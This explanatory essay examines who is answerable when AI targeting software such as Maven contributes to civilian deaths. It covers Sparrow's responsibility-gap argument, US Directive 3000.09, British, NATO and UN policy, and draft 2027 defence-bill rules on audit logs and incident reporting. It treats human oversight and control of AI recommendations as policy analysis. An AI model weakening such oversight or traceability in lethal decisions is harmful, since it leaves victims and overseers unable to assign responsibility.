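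Sharing responsibility with others doesn't reduce anyone's own, though each excuse has some truth in it. A commander can be fully answerable for approving a target without a fresh check while the agency is also answerable for seven years of neglect. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a Guardian article about Minab that blames both the people who failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

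Investigators can start by asking what each party could have changed. Palantir could not have known that a merchant had moved into the warehouse, and holding the company responsible for a false entry in a government database would be unfair. But Palantir designed the screen. If the software hid the date of the picture, or let a user dismiss a warning without giving a reason, the company should be held responsible for that, unless the Pentagon had asked for it. The Pentagon should be held responsible for accepting the design and for what it taught its staff to expect from the tool.

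Allies are the hardest to bring into an inquiry, because one country's investigators can't compel another country's analysts to testify. The Sorgdrager commission, which examined the Dutch strike on Hawija, took more than four years, even though it was investigating its own government. Before a campaign, allies could agree to keep records in the same format and to open them to each other's investigators after a strike that kills civilians.

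### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even complete evidence might not identify anyone responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could be responsible for some deaths caused by future weapons that choose their own targets and learn from experience. In his view, an army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the people it kills.

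Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong target, since they can't predict what a learning machine will do. The commander doesn't control which target the weapon picks, so blaming the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

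This argument fits Maven poorly because a person approves each target. But that person may have little control. If an analyst sees only a label and a ranking, and has six minutes to respond, the software largely determines which targets are approved. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve a system's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it.

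The usual reply is that commanders and states remain answerable whatever tool they use. Just Security explains that command, state and individual criminal responsibility all still apply when AI is involved. A commander who can't predict what a system will recommend can still decide not to use it, or to strike only after somebody has rechecked the target. Commanders already answer for unguided shells, although nobody controls exactly where each one lands.

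Gunners know how widely their shells scatter, while nobody may know how often a new system is wrong. A defender of Sparrow could raise this difference as an objection, but it seems to count against the commander. People who choose to select buildings for destruction using a tool with an unknown error rate can fairly be asked to justify that choice.

The reply is less convincing about criminal punishment, since a commander who honestly trusted the system may be innocent of any crime. But even without a conviction, a commander can be removed from command or made to explain the decision in public, and a state can pay compensation. When software only recommends, there is nearly always someone who should answer for the strike, but it is difficult to prove what that person saw and did. Just Security warns that this becomes much harder when bad data, wrong outputs, operator error and weak oversight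 all contribute to the same strike.

### What American policy covers

The main US policy in this area, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that point out possible targets to an operator. The directive might therefore cover a missile battery's display, but probably not a planning platform that builds a target list days before any weapon is involved.

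Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* supports this reading. The House bill would extend the directive to software that recommends targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls that a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover Maven.

Even for weapons, the central requirement is vague. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the phrase has no definition and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous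 Weapons Rules*.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is mainly about adopting the technology faster. On the same day, Hegseth ordered that suppliers must let the department put their models to "any lawful use". Because a company then can't restrict how the military uses its model, some of the responsibility for misuse shifts from the company to the government. The phrase also doesn't specify how much checking a lawful strike requires.

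### British, NATO and United Nations policy

The British Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI, published with its AI strategy in June 2022, require clear human responsibility for systems that use AI. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and kept when the alliance revised its strategy in 2024, include accountability and traceability. Both sets apply to AI in general, so they cover software that recommends targets, but neither specifies what a log must contain or who may read it after a strike.

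Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes Project ASGARD, a British targeting system intended to cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. The army deployed a prototype in Estonia in 2025, about four months after signing the contract. A person reportedly still decides whether to strike, though officials have not ruled out more autonomy later.

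International agreements are weaker still. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a non-binding Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 and a non-binding Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. A third summit, in Spain in February 2026, produced a declaration that is also non-binding and that the United States and China reportedly did not endorse. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI, which led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026 but did not create a treaty or a duty to keep records.

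Human Rights Watch argues that abstract talk of "responsibility" can obscure legal duties that states already have. It wants states to give victims an accessible way to seek redress, and to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have rules that make systems traceable and explainable. The major military powers are unlikely to accept such a moratorium. Traceability is a more modest demand, and a state that believes its system works well has good reason to want it as a way to prove that.

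### The defence bill for 2027

American law may change sooner. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defence policy each year, could for the first time include detailed rules for software that recommends targets. The House and Senate drafts take different approaches.

Section 1513 of the House bill has the clearer scope. It covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for developing targets, which plainly describes Maven. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the Pentagon would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the section remained in the bill after the committee's vote in June. The bill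 would let the Pentagon decide what "auditability" means, so a log with very little detail might satisfy the requirement. Section 1501 would set up a programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents.

The Senate committee's draft is more specific. It would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and the Pentagon to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, Liang reports. Records of near misses would be especially valuable. If an analyst removed the warehouse from a list at the last minute, nobody would die and no inquiry would follow, but an entry in the repository could lead somebody to correct the database. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

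Individual senators have proposed stricter rules. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained people. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that Adam Schiff's bill would require detailed records of how the military selected its targets and would protect whistleblowers. That protection could matter to an analyst who made a remark about a school or a flour store that no one acted on.

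Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but he worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. This is a fair objection to a law that specifies how a system must work. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to record what the system did, because that duty would apply equally well to a better system.

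The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. By mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also describes the final text as unfinished. If Congress doesn't pass a final version before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under Democratic committee leaders.

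The best compromise for investigators would apply the Senate's record-keeping rule to every system the House bill covers. The Senate's rule alone might cover only weapons, depending on how the final text defines covered systems. Under this compromise, a reporter who asked about a strike like the one that killed al-Rawi might still get no answer, but Central Command could no longer say it had no way of knowing.
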